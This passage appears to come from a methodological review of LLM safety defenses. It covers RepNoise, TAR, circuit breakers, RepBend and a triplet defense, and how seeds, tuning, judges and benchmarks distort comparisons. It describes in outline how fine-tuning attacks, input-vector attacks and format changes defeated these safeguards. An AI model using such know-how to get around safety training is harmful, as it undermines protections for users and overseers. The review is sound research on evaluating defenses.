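Simko and colleagues do not mention repeating their training runs, so the triplet defense's results could depend heavily on the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of a run such as the order of the training data. When researchers checked two related defenses from 2024, a different seed or data order was enough to turn a reported success into a failure for both.

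Studies that retune every method they compare are rarer. In the best example, from preference training, one group tuned DPO and seven alternative losses with the same kind of hyperparameter search. Many of the reported differences disappeared, but one remained.

### Defenses meant to survive fine-tuning

Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defense are meant to withstand harmful or manipulated inputs. Anyone who downloads an open model can also fine-tune it on harmful examples, which easily removes ordinary safety training. Two defenses from 2024 are meant to withstand this fine-tuning too. Researchers test them by fine-tuning the defended model and measuring how harmful it becomes.

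Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced the first, known as RepNoise. Its loss is

L = L_safe + α L_noise − β L_harm

L_safe is the ordinary language-model loss on safe answers. L_harm is the same loss on harmful answers, so subtracting it trains the model to make those answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the hidden states on harmful answers are from random noise at each layer. RepNoise is meant to leave no usable pattern in these states, whereas circuit breakers only redirect them.

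The second, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Its main version targets knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Training first pushes the hidden states on such text towards random vectors. It then repeatedly simulates a short, 64-step fine-tuning attack and adjusts the model so that its predictions on this text stay as uncertain as possible throughout the attack. Another loss term keeps the hidden states on other text close to their original values, as circuit breakers do.

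### Random seeds in RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues used a classifier to score the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat scored between 0.47 and 0.74 in their six main tests, while the model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. These results all used seed 42. An appendix reports three of the tests for two more seeds.

| Model | Lower learning rate, 1,000 examples | Higher learning rate, 1,000 examples | Higher learning rate, 10,000 examples |
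|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise, seed 42 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| RepNoise, seed 7 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| RepNoise, seed 17 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

*Harmfulness after fine-tuning, from Rosati and colleagues.*

In the hardest of these tests, the defense held with one seed and failed completely with the other two. The three-seed average is 0.54, compared with 0.12 in the main results.

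Rosati and colleagues write that they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the method is so sensitive. That reason is partly valid, since no run scored near the average of 0.54. But they could have listed the runs separately, and someone who read only the main results would not know that two of three seeds had failed. Computing time was probably not the obstacle, since training the defense took just under two hours and the longest of these fine-tuning tests took 26 minutes.

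The appendix is also inconsistent. Its text describes seed 17 as more robust than the others and able to withstand even longer fine-tuning at the higher learning rate, but the table shows it failing both tests at that rate. One sentence states that the seeds "were cherry-picked", but a "not" is almost certainly missing, given the surrounding argument and another appendix that describes seed 42 as chosen at random.

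Other settings mattered as much as the seed. In the hardest test, doubling the learning rate used to train the defense raised harmfulness from 0.12 to 0.74, and training for two passes over the data instead of one raised it to 0.78. The defense worked with the weight β at 0.001, but harmfulness was 0.38 with β at 0.01 and 0.75 with β at 0.0001. The paper is also inconsistent about β, which multiplies the harmful-answer term in the main equation but the noise term in the training algorithm. Since α is 1 and β is 0.001, someone who implemented the wrong version would get both weights wrong by a factor of 1,000.

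Rosati and colleagues chose RepNoise's settings from a grid of 630 possible combinations, but tried a competing defense, Vaccine, at two settings. They also report results from their search on the hardest of their main tests, so they probably tuned RepNoise partly on tests that the paper then reports. Unequal tuning and tuning on the reported tests are both familiar problems from metric learning. The paper gives p < 0.001 for RepNoise's advantage, but its main results come from a single seed, so that figure can't account for variation between seeds.

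Settings found for one model did not suit another. Each model got its own search, and the best learning rate for Llama-2-13B and a series of Qwen models was 50 times the best rate for Llama-2-7B. This makes it more plausible that reusing Llama settings hurt the triplet defense's performance on Mistral-7B.

A more recent test found similar variation. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) proposes a defense called BECON and compares it with RepNoise. Its main tables use one seed, and RepNoise outperformed BECON in two of the test conditions. The researchers then repeated those two conditions with three seeds.

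| Test condition | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer fine-tuning | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| Longer fine-tuning | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Different learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Different learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

*Harmful score, where lower is better, from* Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers.

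In the two repeated conditions, RepNoise beat BECON only with the first seed, the one used in the main tables. That single run overstated the older method's performance, so single-run errors don't always favour the newer method. But the researchers chose these conditions because BECON, their own method, had lost there. Luck had probably helped BECON in some of the conditions it won, and repeating only the losses leaves those errors uncorrected.

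Three seeds are too few to settle which method is better on average. In the first condition, RepNoise's standard deviation is 14.84, so its mean has a standard error of about 8.6 points, which is larger than BECON's 6.8-point lead. The repeats do show that BECON is far more consistent, with standard deviations of 1.66 and 0.79.

### An outside test of RepNoise and TAR

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the released RepNoise and TAR models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They were not proposing a defense of their own, and they consulted the inventors of both methods to confirm that their tests were set up correctly.

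Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier, except that they shuffled the fine-tuning data. The original code had turned shuffling off, so the test always produced the same result. They ran each test five times. The published scores lay within the range they found, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model.

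The randomness here comes only from the test, because Qi and colleagues kept the defended model fixed, whereas Rosati and colleagues appear to have varied the seed used to train the defense in the RepNoise appendix.

The distinction matters because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. At p = 0.3, that is 83%. Picking the best result was misleading in metric learning, but the best of five attacks fairly measures what a persistent attacker would achieve. A defender can also train several models and release the best one, but needs fresh tests to tell whether that model is better or was only lucky in the tests used to choose it.

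The TAR results were similar. Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25% and the defended model started at about that level. According to the original paper, two of three fine-tuning tests did not raise its accuracy, and the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each test five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

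Qi and colleagues also found that the attacks succeeded more consistently against both defenses when they replaced the inventors' custom training code with a widely used library or made small changes to the fine-tuning settings. The first released TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45% without any fine-tuning when they put the questions in the model's standard chat format and read the answers from its full replies.

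They also doubted the inventors' claims that RepNoise and TAR remove harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and the TAR model's biological knowledge largely returned after fine-tuning on text whose content TAR was never meant to remove. Unrelated data could not have restored knowledge that was gone. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise defends against harmless fine-tuning, but in their own results, fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset raised harmfulness more with RepNoise (from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale) than without it (from 1.02 to 1.68).

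The original TAR evaluation had measured the weapons-knowledge models' general ability with one multiple-choice test, MMLU. Broader tests showed much more damage.

| Test | No defense | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

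*Percent, averaged over five runs, from Qi and colleagues. Higher is better except in the last row.*

The model lost about ten points on MMLU. It lost nearly its entire score in school mathematics, often because its answers were nonsense. It also answered general harmful requests more often than before, perhaps because the training had damaged its existing refusals.

TAR's main results hid another weakness because they were averages over 28 fine-tuning tests. Many were variations on the same test, and only two were of the kind that largely defeated the defense. If 26 tests left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be 28%, which looks close to guessing, even though an attacker could recover the knowledge with either of those two.

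Qi and colleagues tested released models and did not retrain either defense with better settings. Their results show that these models were weaker than reported, but not whether a better-tuned version would resist attacks. They acknowledge this, and add that both methods may still make attacks more difficult in some cases.

### The seeding fault in TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the effect of data order in an updated version of their paper and traced the original result to a fault in a widely used software library. The library had replaced their seeds with a default one, so the test attacks shuffled the data only in orders that had already come up during the defense's training. This was an accidental form of a common flaw in metric learning, where researchers chose settings using the test images.

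Qi and colleagues also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biological material the defense was supposed to suppress. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, changing the question format no longer raised its accuracy, but the model was much more likely to give garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?"

With the seeding fault corrected, TAR's results still varied after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning but were consistent for the first 500. The updated paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas the original claimed up to 5,000. The updated paper also averages each result over three seeds.

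Part of TAR's advantage remained. Averaged over 26 fine-tuning tests, accuracy on the biological questions was 35.2% with TAR, compared with 61.3% for the best of four other methods and 70.5% with no defense. In the chemical and cyber domains, accuracy with TAR was also closer to chance than with any competing method. These differences are too large to attribute to random seeds. But an attacker can continue past 500 steps, and defended models lost between about 8 and 13 points on ordinary MMLU questions.

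The tests had also influenced the design of the defense. When one kind of attack broke an early version, Tamirisa and colleagues added a shorter form of that attack to the training. Accuracy after the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 tests fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Fixing a known weakness is sensible, but the rival methods weren't adjusted in the same way, and the improvement may not carry over to attacks that nobody has tried.

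*TamperTest*, a 2026 benchmark, measures a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning rather than only before and after. This should make comparisons less dependent on an arbitrary stopping point, such as 500 or 1,000 steps. Researchers still need to choose the fine-tuning settings well.

### Tuning the defense and tuning the test

A metric learning test uses a fixed set of photographs, which stays equally difficult whichever loss is used. Testing a defense involves searching for weaknesses, so the result also depends on the settings of the search. Researchers who compare two defenses therefore have to tune both the older defense and the attack used against each one.

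Let A(s, t) be the attack success rate for a defense with settings s under a test with settings t. A fair score for a defense is

R = min over s of max over t of A(s, t)

The best version of a defense is the one whose most successful attack succeeds least often. Only versions that leave the model useful should count, and every defense should get the same budget for the search over versions and the same budget for the search over attacks.

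A made-up example shows how neglecting either search can change a comparison.

| Defense | Existing test | Test tuned against this defense |
|---|---|---|
| Old defense, published settings | 30% | 35% |
| Old defense, retuned | 15% | 20% |
| New defense | 5% | 20% |

A paper that runs the existing test on the old defense's published settings would report 30% against 5%. After both the old defense and the test are tuned, the two defenses are equal at 20%. Tuning the test matters more for the new defense here, because its inventors would have checked their method against the existing test while developing it. A weak test can also make an old defense look better than it is, but the new one usually benefits more because it was designed with that test in mind.

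The original test of circuit breakers was undertuned. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-tested the released models with a better-tuned attack on their input vectors, and the attack's success rate rose from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3-8B and from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral-7B. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. The original figures were therefore far too low, but the new test can't show whether circuit breakers help, because the attack always succeeded with or without them.

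Schwinn and Geisler themselves call this kind of test unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can't alter the input vectors. They consider it relevant mainly to open models, and otherwise useful as a check on unusually good results. Simko and colleagues later ran a six-setting attack of the same type, which distinguished better between the defenses.

### Eight preference losses with equal tuning

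Preference training has a much better comparison. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO, a loss from 2023, and seven later ones. It first appeared in February 2025, and a fuller version came out at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

All eight losses give each answer a score r, which rises with the probability that the model gives it. They differ in how they compute the score and in how they use it. Four are pairwise, like DPO, and depend only on the gap between the preferred answer's score r⁺ and the dispreferred answer's score r⁻. The other four are pointwise and push each score separately. Typical examples of each are

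pairwise: L = −ln σ(β [r⁺ − r⁻])

pointwise: L = −ln σ(β r⁺) − ln σ(−β r⁻)

where σ is again the sigmoid function and β is a constant. With β at 1, suppose the scores are 3 and 1 for one pair of answers and 1 and −1 for another. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the pairwise loss is 0.13 for both. The pointwise loss is 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second, because it also penalizes the first pair's dispreferred answer for having a positive score. The triplet and contrastive losses in metric learning differ in a similar way.

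Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes for a fair comparison. In their original form, they had no β and combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, while the other methods do the fine-tuning first. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a separate supervised stage and a β, then tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

On AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Adding the separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. In a comparison of the original methods, DPO's lead of almost nine points would have seemed to come from its loss rather than the training procedure. Tuning β had an even larger effect in one case, adding 43.4 points to ASFT's win rate on summarizing Reddit posts.

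After tuning, the losses compared as follows.

| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries, 3B model | ArenaHard, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | **21.5** |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | **92.6** | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
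| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

*Win rate in percent as scored by a language-model judge, from Gorbatovski and colleagues. ArenaHard is a set of difficult prompts. Bold marks the best result in each column.*

On the summaries, seven of the eight losses lie within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so there is no meaningful ranking among the seven.

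On ArenaHard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, averaging 20.1% against 15.3%. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so chance would produce this exact split 1.4% of the time. The gaps between individual losses are less certain. For example, DPO leads APO-Zero by 1.7 points, but their confidence intervals overlap. The split between pairwise and pointwise losses also appeared on every measure with Mistral-7B. It held on the 8B model's AlpacaEval results when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, so one lucky setting can't explain it.

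The other main difference, how a loss computes the score, had no consistent effect. Within the pairwise group, no later loss clearly improved on DPO in the ArenaHard test. SimPO scored 2.5 points higher, but the intervals overlap. DPO achieved about 87% of the total improvement over supervised training, nearly the same share that the 2006 contrastive loss achieved on Cars196 in the metric learning re-comparison. The match is a coincidence, but in both fields most of the benefit came from training with any reasonable loss.

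Even the remaining difference depends on the task. On the 3B model, the results were mixed and the losses performed much alike. When the supervised stage used only 3% of its usual data, ASFT, the weakest loss in the main tests, beat two pairwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt, which matters most when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. They support this with small controlled experiments.

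The study itself appears to have chosen each method's best settings using the same benchmarks it reports, which probably raises all the scores and may favour the loss whose scores vary most between settings. Its confidence intervals also seem to cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The RepNoise results show that training runs can differ greatly, although nothing suggests that preference losses vary as much.

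In metric learning, the contrastive loss matched or beat the triplet loss after equal tuning, but in preference training the relative losses did better. The form of a loss is evidently a poor guide to which method will perform better in a new setting, so a developer can't use these results to choose between the triplet defense's relative loss and the absolute one in circuit breakers.

### Comparisons among representation-based defenses

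No independent group appears to have published a comparison that retunes circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defense and tunes the attacks against each. Wertheizer and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues each did part of this, but both groups were proposing rival methods. Qi and colleagues and Schwinn and Geisler were not proposing a defense, but they tuned only the tests, not the defenses.

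Even a comparison that runs several defenses through the same tests can have basic flaws. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a version of TAR to refuse harmful requests and compared it with other defenses after five fine-tuning attacks.

| Defense | Base model | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B | 72.5 |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | 84.8 |
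| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 74.5 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B | 63.9 |

*Average in percent, from Tamirisa and colleagues.*

RepNoise started from a different model than TAR, so comparing the two repeats the metric learning error of comparing losses on different networks. The comparison with circuit breakers is fairer because they used the same base model as TAR, but they were designed to resist harmful inputs, not fine-tuning. TAR leads ordinary refusal training by 8.6 points, but its conversational quality on MT-Bench dropped from 8.1 to 6.3, while circuit breakers scored 8.0.

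## How scoring methods can distort a comparison of defenses

Even after researchers tune every defense and attack equally well, the scoring method can decide which defense wins. When Simko and colleagues attacked the input vectors of Llama-3-8B, RepBend beat circuit breakers according to one judge and lost to them according to another. In the same paper, RepBend's score fell by 3.5 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test but by 26 points in school mathematics.

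### Judges compared with human ratings

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports that judges do little better than guessing on answers obtained through attacks. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and ran five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only the answers that StrongREJECT scored as harmful. People then rated each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated compliance regardless of whether the model's instructions would have worked.

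Human raters considered only about 22% of the answers harmful (1,437 of 6,642), although StrongREJECT had flagged all of them. This result doesn't give a general error rate for StrongREJECT, because it depends on the mix of attacks, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The paper swaps the percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It also gives the number of ratings as both 6,642 and 6,442. The larger number is right, because the researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired raters did the other 4,272.

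The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers. Half the answers for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper reports average accuracy over all the requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

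Changing the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge ranked a random harmful answer above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes. When three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

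To estimate how much these errors inflate attack success rates, the researchers used

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

where precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. In the paper's main example, this correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes many attempts at each request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

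The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. At a precision of 22%, five flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer about 70% of the time if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, since judges tend to repeat their errors on the same requests.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Suppose a judge classifies 900 obvious refusals correctly and is right on 55 of 100 flagged answers. Its overall accuracy is then 95.5%. A judge can therefore agree with people on most answers and still be unreliable on the ones that determine the attack success rate.

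Nobody rated the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless, so the correction can only lower a success rate. A full correction would also add the harmful answers that the judge missed:

true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × miss rate

The miss rate here is the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. If the reported rate is 30%, precision is 50% and the miss rate is 10%, the true rate is 15% + 7% = 22%, whereas the simpler formula gives 15%.

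None of the four models had a representation-based defense. The researchers suggest that the garbled output of circuit breakers may make judging even harder, but they did not test this. Some support comes from *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), which cites a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges raise more false alarms on circuit-breaker models than on other models.

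Better judges may remove part of the problem. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two recent general-purpose models, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For final answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That result is based on only 80 examples, and other recent judges do much worse. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two new safety judges differed by about 30% in attack success rate on the same two models. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges scored about 280,000 answers and all agreed on only 22%, less than the 25% expected from three coin flips. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges recognize violent content better than unsafe financial advice.

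### Judge disagreement in tests of the defenses

The attack on input vectors by Simko and colleagues shows how much this matters when ranking defenses.

| Llama-3-8B model | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 90% | 29% | 61 |
| RepBend | 73% | 39% | 34 |
| Triplet defense | 66% | 12% | 54 |
| Triplet defense with hard negatives | 76% | 5% | 71 |

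*Attack success rate on 41 requests, with differences in percentage points, from Simko and colleagues.*

The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges nearly agree on the undefended model but disagree widely on the defended ones. Adding hard negatives makes the triplet defense look worse with the HarmBench judge and better with StrongREJECT. A difference in strictness alone would not explain this, because it would affect every model similarly and leave the ranking unchanged. The pattern does fit the HarmBench judge's suspected bias towards an answer's opening. Simko and colleagues show an example that this judge scored as harmful although it was practically harmless, but they report no systematic human ratings, so the true rates are unknown.

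The order of circuit breakers and RepBend also reverses, although with 41 requests either difference could be chance. Yousefpour and colleagues introduced RepBend using mainly the HarmBench judge, which is the one that favours RepBend here. They had no particular reason to avoid this standard judge, but a reader who saw only its results would get a one-sided picture.

Beyer and colleagues compared the same two judges on 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under 10 attacks. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, but the difference varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and 24% across models. The difference varied even among four models derived from Mistral-7B. This study also had no human ratings, but at least one of the judges must be wrong wherever they disagree.

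In another example, Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated from a chart that an automatic judge had rated o1's responses safe for 274 of 313 harmful requests (88%) and Claude's for 247 (79%). If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. After people checked the answers, the rates were 92% and 90%, a difference that would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The automatic scores were too low for both models, but much more so for Claude. Larger internal tests still supported the original paper's overall conclusion.

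### Multiple-choice tests and damage to written answers

A defense that damages the model can also look harmless if the capability tests are too easy. Simko and colleagues tested the released RepBend model on several standard benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Llama-3-8B model | MMLU | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written | GSM8K |
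|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 63.7 | 51.7 | 46.4 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 63.6 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 60.3 | 60.1 | 2.1 | 49.1 |
| Triplet defense | 63.9 | 55.4 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Triplet defense with hard negatives | 63.4 | 57.3 | 44.6 | 74.9 |

*Percent, from Simko and colleagues. GSM8K requires written solutions.*

RepBend gained more than 8 points on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and lost 44 on the written version. In a typical multiple-choice test, software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. The model doesn't write an answer, so the test can't detect one that starts well and then deteriorates.

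Small defects also accumulate over a long answer. Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance of breaking down at each token. This would hardly affect a one-token choice, but only 64% of 150-token solutions would avoid a breakdown, and a score of 75% would fall to 48%. RepBend's mathematics score fell by about that much, and TAR also lost far more in school mathematics than on MMLU. Simko and colleagues show a RepBend solution that sets up the right calculation and then turns into meaningless syllables. The collapse on written TruthfulQA is too large for this explanation alone, since those answers are usually short.

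Yousefpour and colleagues reported much less damage. On Llama-3-8B, their average over eight capability tests, including GSM8K, fell only from 67.14 to 65.90, a total loss of about 10 points across the eight tests. If GSM8K had fallen by 26 points, the other seven tests would have had to gain about 16 points between them, so the two reports are hard to reconcile. The released model may differ from the one in the RepBend paper, or the groups may have formatted the questions differently. On Mistral-7B, Simko and colleagues found no loss on GSM8K and a fall of only 4 points on written TruthfulQA, so RepBend doesn't always cause this damage.

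Averaging can hide a serious failure here, as it did in TAR's main results. Yousefpour and colleagues ranked methods by an overall score that weights safety, over-refusal and average capability equally. A 26-point loss on one of eight capability tests lowers that score by only 1.1 points, which a 3.3-point drop in the average attack success rate would offset.

### Measuring how far hidden states move

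Simko and colleagues also introduced a measure of whether a defense carries over to harmful text in other formats, the Mean Minimum Distance Ratio (MMDR). They took 159 harmful requests with answers and made variants of each by randomly changing capital letters and translating it into five languages. Let h and h′ be the old and new hidden states for the original text, and v and v′ those for a variant. Then

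MMDR = average over requests of [ smallest value of d(v′, v) / d(h′, h) among the variants ]

with the result averaged over layers. If the defense moves the original text's state by 100 units, a French translation's by 95 and a randomly capitalized version's by 76, the request contributes 0.76. A value near 1 is meant to show that the defense treats variants like the original.

| Llama-3-8B model | MMDR, straight-line distance | MMDR, cosine distance |
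|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Circuit-breaker-like variant | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| RepBend-like variant | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Full triplet loss | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Full triplet loss with hard negatives | 0.80 | 0.70 |

*From Simko and colleagues.*

The harmful part of the triplet loss also trains the model to increase the distance d(h′, h), which gives the method an advantage on scores that use this distance. Dividing one movement by another does not remove the advantage, because a stronger push raises the ratio too. Suppose the old states of a text and its translation are 10 units apart, and training moves both to the same point. If that point is 20 units from the original text's old state, the translation has moved at least 10 units, so the ratio of its movement to the original's could be as low as 0.5. At 100 units the ratio is at least 0.9, and at 1,500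 it is at least 0.993. A method that gathers harmful states far from their old positions will therefore tend to score well. Circuit breakers do not gather harmful states, and they stop pushing once a state is at right angles to its old one, so this measure puts them at a disadvantage whether or not their answers are safe.

MMDR can also be high for a useless defense. If a defense moved every state by a tenth of a unit, the ratio would be 1, but the model's answers might not change. If it moved harmless text just as far as harmful text, MMDR would not reflect the damage, because it uses only harmful text. Even a total collapse would score close to 1 if all the states ended up far from where they started.

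In the published results, MMDR partly matches safety. The triplet versions have the highest MMDR and best resist the attack on input vectors. But RepBend scores higher than circuit breakers on both versions of MMDR, even though the attack succeeded more often against RepBend, as measured by StrongREJECT.

Taking the smallest ratio also affects the ranking. Measured by cosine distance, the triplet defense with hard negatives had lower, and therefore worse, ratios than the full triplet loss without them in all five languages, for example 0.88 versus 1.00 in German. It did slightly better only on random capitalization, with 0.84 versus 0.83. Its MMDR is still higher, presumably because capitalized variants often give the smallest ratio. For translated attacks, the detailed results favor the full triplet loss without hard negatives.

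A similar problem affects the evidence that RepBend separates harmful from harmless prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues took the increased distance between the two kinds of hidden state as a sign that the model might distinguish the prompts better. But RepBend's push has no limit, so some increase in distance is almost guaranteed. The prompts also came from WildJailbreak, one of the collections used in training. Unlike Recall@1 and NMI, which hid real differences between embeddings in metric learning, distance measures can show differences that have little to do with the model's answers. Distance measures are still useful for understanding what training did or noticing a collapse.

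### Separating harmful text by its source or style

Simko and colleagues paired general conversations from UltraChat with harmful examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which include many elaborate jailbreak prompts. In their training data, a text's source therefore always indicates its label, and the model could lower the loss partly by responding to differences in style. RepBend's harmless examples are more varied, which should reduce this problem.

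*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be in classifiers that read hidden states. Each classifier was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection. On Llama-3.1-8B, one classifier was 99.5% accurate on new examples from the same sources but recognized only 29% of HarmBench requests. Another, trained on a different harmful collection, recognized 7.5%. A method that only counts words and short phrases also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar sources.

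They then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, for instance by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the harmless requests derived from one collection, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them. It had evidently learned much more about phrasing than about harm. This mistake is especially easy to make when training on a single pair of collections, though.

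*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a broader set of 18 collections with 105,000 prompts. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. These drops are much milder than the failures Wang and colleagues found, partly because AUC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the Llama classifier recognized only 43% of HarmBench requests.

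The raw hidden states also predicted which collection a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the collection lowered accuracy on unseen collections by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about source and harm therefore seems to overlap. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing 14 identified ones barely changed the result.

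Later work suggests that hidden states contain more transferable information than these classifiers used. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt, then read the model's hidden state. This raised the average AUC on unseen collections by up to about 4 points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", and they don't claim that their classifier detects harm itself. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that also take images in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They report that detectors trained on only one class confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones. Their contrastive method, which learns from both classes, did better on unseen kinds of attack.

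These are tests of classifiers, and a defense that changes the model may behave differently. RepBend clearly responds to more than the source of its training data. Yousefpour and colleagues found that only 0.3% of plain HarmBench requests succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, although RepBend was not trained on HarmBench. But that low rate doesn't rule out damage to the model's answers to harmless requests with similar phrasing. The high rates of garbled answers to borderline questions are consistent with such damage, but no published experiment seems to have separated the effects of style and meaning in these defenses.

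### Small datasets and inconsistent test settings

Many safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. Even with 150 requests and 75 successes, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Researchers also choose their subsets differently and often don't explain how, so others have to rerun every baseline on their own subset. This can increase the total computation used across the field, even though each paper uses less by testing fewer requests.

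Minor choices in the test code can also change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the chat format and numerical precision. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the effect of the system prompt is too large to be noise. On Llama-2, one formatting error reduced the success rate from 91% to 63%. Such an error makes a defense look stronger and is easy to miss because the test still runs normally.

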